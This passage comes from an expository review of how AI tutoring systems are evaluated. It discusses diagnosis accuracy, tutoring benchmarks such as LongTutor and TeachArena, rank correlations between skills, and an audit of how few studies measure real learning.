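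A tutor's weakest step also limits its overall success. In Liang and colleagues' OmniEdu study, the most accurate model diagnosed learners correctly 54% of the time on the LongTutor benchmark. If the right help always required the right diagnosis, a tutor built on that model would succeed in at most 54% of such cases, however well it worded its hints. In practice, the tutor could exceed that limit, because a clear general explanation sometimes helps a misdiagnosed learner.

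Real tutoring is more forgiving in another way, since a tutor can try again. If 59% of first attempts succeed, and the tutor notices every failure and makes an equally good second attempt, the total rises to

0.59 + 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.83.

But the tutor has to notice the failure, which is the purpose of the final check. A tutor that never sets 304 − 126 may not find out that it needs to try again. A test of single steps doesn't measure this ability to recover, which may matter more than a few extra points on any one step.

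### Better parts, same teaching

The calculation assumes that improving a step at least doesn't harm the others. *RegulaTutor* tests this fairly directly. It describes software that searches a learner's history for relevant records, interprets them, and then instructs a language model how to teach. Repeated errors on one idea, for example, lead to a step-by-step explanation and a question linked to an earlier attempt.

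The researchers ran several models on LongTutor's 1,000 cases with and without the software. The table shows how much each of the benchmark's three scores changed with the software. Changes in evidence and diagnosis are in percentage points, and changes in teaching are in points on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Model | Evidence | Diagnosis | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, average of four versions | +25.7 | +21.8 | +0.02 |
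| DeepSeek-v4-pro | +10.9 | +0.9 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +18.2 | −7.9 | +0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −4.8 | +3.3 | −0.30 |
| Kimi K3 | −1.2 | +7.7 | +0.70 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | −7.5 | +12.9 | +0.64 |

The small Qwen model became much better at finding evidence and diagnosing learners, but its teaching score hardly moved. The two models whose teaching improved most became slightly worse at using evidence. A developer could not have predicted the teaching scores from the evidence scores alone.

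The software also gives the model teaching instructions, which may improve its teaching without a better diagnosis. A small model may also be unable to use the diagnosis it receives. Or the teaching score may be at fault, since it comes from an AI judge, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, which graded its own teaching in the last row. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the underlying model, a rival program called DeepTutor got the highest teaching score, 3.89, although only 37.9% of its diagnoses were right, compared with 48.2% for the model alone. Either good teaching on this benchmark doesn't depend much on the diagnosis, or the judge's scores don't reflect the diagnosis's effect on teaching.

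The researchers also trained the Qwen model in three rounds on corrected examples of the evidence-finding steps. The training raised the model's evidence score from 20.0% to 28.2% when it worked alone, but lowered its score from 56.2% to 43.7% inside the final version of the software, so a test of the model alone would have missed the drop. On a separate set of 100 cases, the score inside the software rose from 70.7% to 83.3%, but the researchers had used that set repeatedly during development, so the drop on the 1,000 cases is the better guide.

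### Whether the same models do well at everything

If teaching were a single ability, models would finish in roughly the same order on every part of TeachArena, and one part could replace the rest. Chen and colleagues compared these orders using rank correlations, which are 1 when two parts put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The last column gives the range of true values roughly compatible with each result, given that there were only 17 models.

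| Parts compared | Rank correlation | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment and tutoring | 0.24 | −0.3 to 0.65 |
| Tutoring and course work | 0.21 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| Judgment and course work | 0.58 | 0.1 to 0.8 |

Some models ranked very differently from one part to another. GPT-5.5 was fourth on course work and sixteenth on tutoring, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was twelfth on course work and second on tutoring. The median gap between a model's best and worst ranks was seven places. Only Claude Opus 4.8 finished in the top three on all three parts.

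Chen and colleagues conclude that judgment, tutoring and course work need different mechanisms, and they caution against treating teaching ability as one property of a model. They may well be right, but these results are only suggestive. The ranges in the table are wide and overlap heavily. They should probably be even wider, because the 17 models include four from Google and four from OpenAI, and models from one company tend to share strengths. All four Google models, for example, ranked lower on course work than on tutoring.

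The low correlation between judgment and tutoring also depends heavily on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.55. That isn't a fair estimate of the true correlation, because it excludes the two models that fit worst, but a result based on 17 models shouldn't change this much when two are removed.

Noise in the tutoring scores could also lower the measured correlations. Those scores span only 0.09, compared with 0.31 for course work, and each comes from a single run. If half the variance in tutoring scores came from chance, a measured correlation of 0.24 would correspond to a true one of about 0.34. Running every model five times would resolve much of this uncertainty and cost far less than a school trial.

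### How often studies join the steps

Adak and colleagues audited 88 studies to see how many connect the parts of tutoring. Nine combine an estimate of the learner's state, help that depends on that estimate, an explicit teaching policy, and a later result for the learner or the task. Ten measure learning in real people, and one measures transfer or delayed retention.

Adak and colleagues warn that these are not failure rates, because a paper that introduces a better learner model or grader may never have claimed that anyone learned more. They also give counts for studies that come closer to such a claim. Ten of the 62 studies with an explicit teaching policy measured human learning. The same ten were the only ones that did so among the 34 that reported a later result of any kind.

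Only the Taipei trial by Chung and colleagues is in both the group of nine and the group of ten. It adapted the order of the problems but not the chatbot's replies, so even this trial does not show whether a tutor that diagnoses a misconception and fits its explanation to it teaches better than one that doesn't.

The count of nine is also somewhat generous. It includes the study by Borchers and Shou, in which no family received the messages that the models suggested, and LongTutor, in which the learner exists only as a record. Adak and colleagues don't require the result to feed back into the tutor's next decision, so they call this combination a path and not a closed loop.

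Other choices could make the counts too low. Adak and colleagues marked a feature as absent whenever a paper was ambiguous, and their search ended on August 31, 2026. They don't present the 88 studies as a representative sample of the field.

They also distinguish between building a connection and showing that it works. A system that passes its estimate of the girl's knowledge to the model has the connection. To show that the connection works, researchers would have to remove or change the estimate and find that the help changes and that this change contributes to better results. Similarly, a tutor's choice of help needs evidence that it suits the learner's condition, and a claim about lasting learning needs a later test or a new kind of problem. Most of the 88 studies fall well short of this, and in 49 of them the strongest evidence is ratings of teaching quality.

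### What partial tests are good for

Hardly any benchmark designers promised a complete test, so it would be unfair to blame them for not delivering one. Macina and colleagues offered MathTutorBench as a quick filter before studies with students. Chen and colleagues write that TeachArena does not certify a tutor for use in schools, and that schools deploy a whole system, which includes learner tracking, safeguards and human oversight as well as a model. Readers could infer a stronger claim from their coverage table, but not from their discussion of limitations.

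Testing prerequisites is also sensible, and evidence from human tutors supports it. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) compared tutors' scores on training lessons with how well they used the same skills in real sessions. Across 405 tutor-lesson pairs, tutors who scored one standard deviation higher in training scored 0.25 standard deviations higher in practice. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a tutor at the 84th percentile in training would be at about the 60th in practice.

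The connection is real but weak, and it varied by skill. The correlation between training and practice scores was 0.28 for giving praise and −0.02 for reacting to students' errors. Many tutors scored close to the maximum in training, in practice or in both, which makes any connection harder to detect. The result for errors therefore doesn't prove that the training was useless. Still, the girl who writes 45 mostly needs a tutor who reacts well to errors, and the training score gave almost no information about that skill.

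Separate tests are also useful because a combined score can hide a weakness in one part. TeachArena's overall score is the average of its three parts. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-Max had similar overall scores (0.686 and 0.677), but Kimi was 0.078 ahead on tutoring, nearly the whole gap between the best and worst of the 17 models, and 0.054 behind on course work. A school that wants a chat tutor and a university that wants help with its gradebooks should therefore choose differently between them. Averaging can also reward a bad plan, as Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz found when their score favoured repeating one activity.

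Trials have the same weakness. The Tennessee trial produced one combined result for the practice software and the chatbot, and only the message logs showed how little students had used the chatbot.

Adding more criteria to a checklist doesn't solve this problem. Ding and Magerko propose judging an educational assistant on ten components, including how clearly it explains its decisions, accessibility, privacy, and coordination among teachers and students. Reviewers would answer questions such as whether the assistant fosters transfer, with a yes or no or on a scale, and the answers could be combined into a single index. The list covers things that schools care about and that most tutoring benchmarks ignore. But Ding and Magerko call the current version mainly conceptual and report no scores for any system. A teacher who gives the girl 304 − 126 and watches how she handles the zero would know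 more about transfer than a reviewer who has read a few chats.
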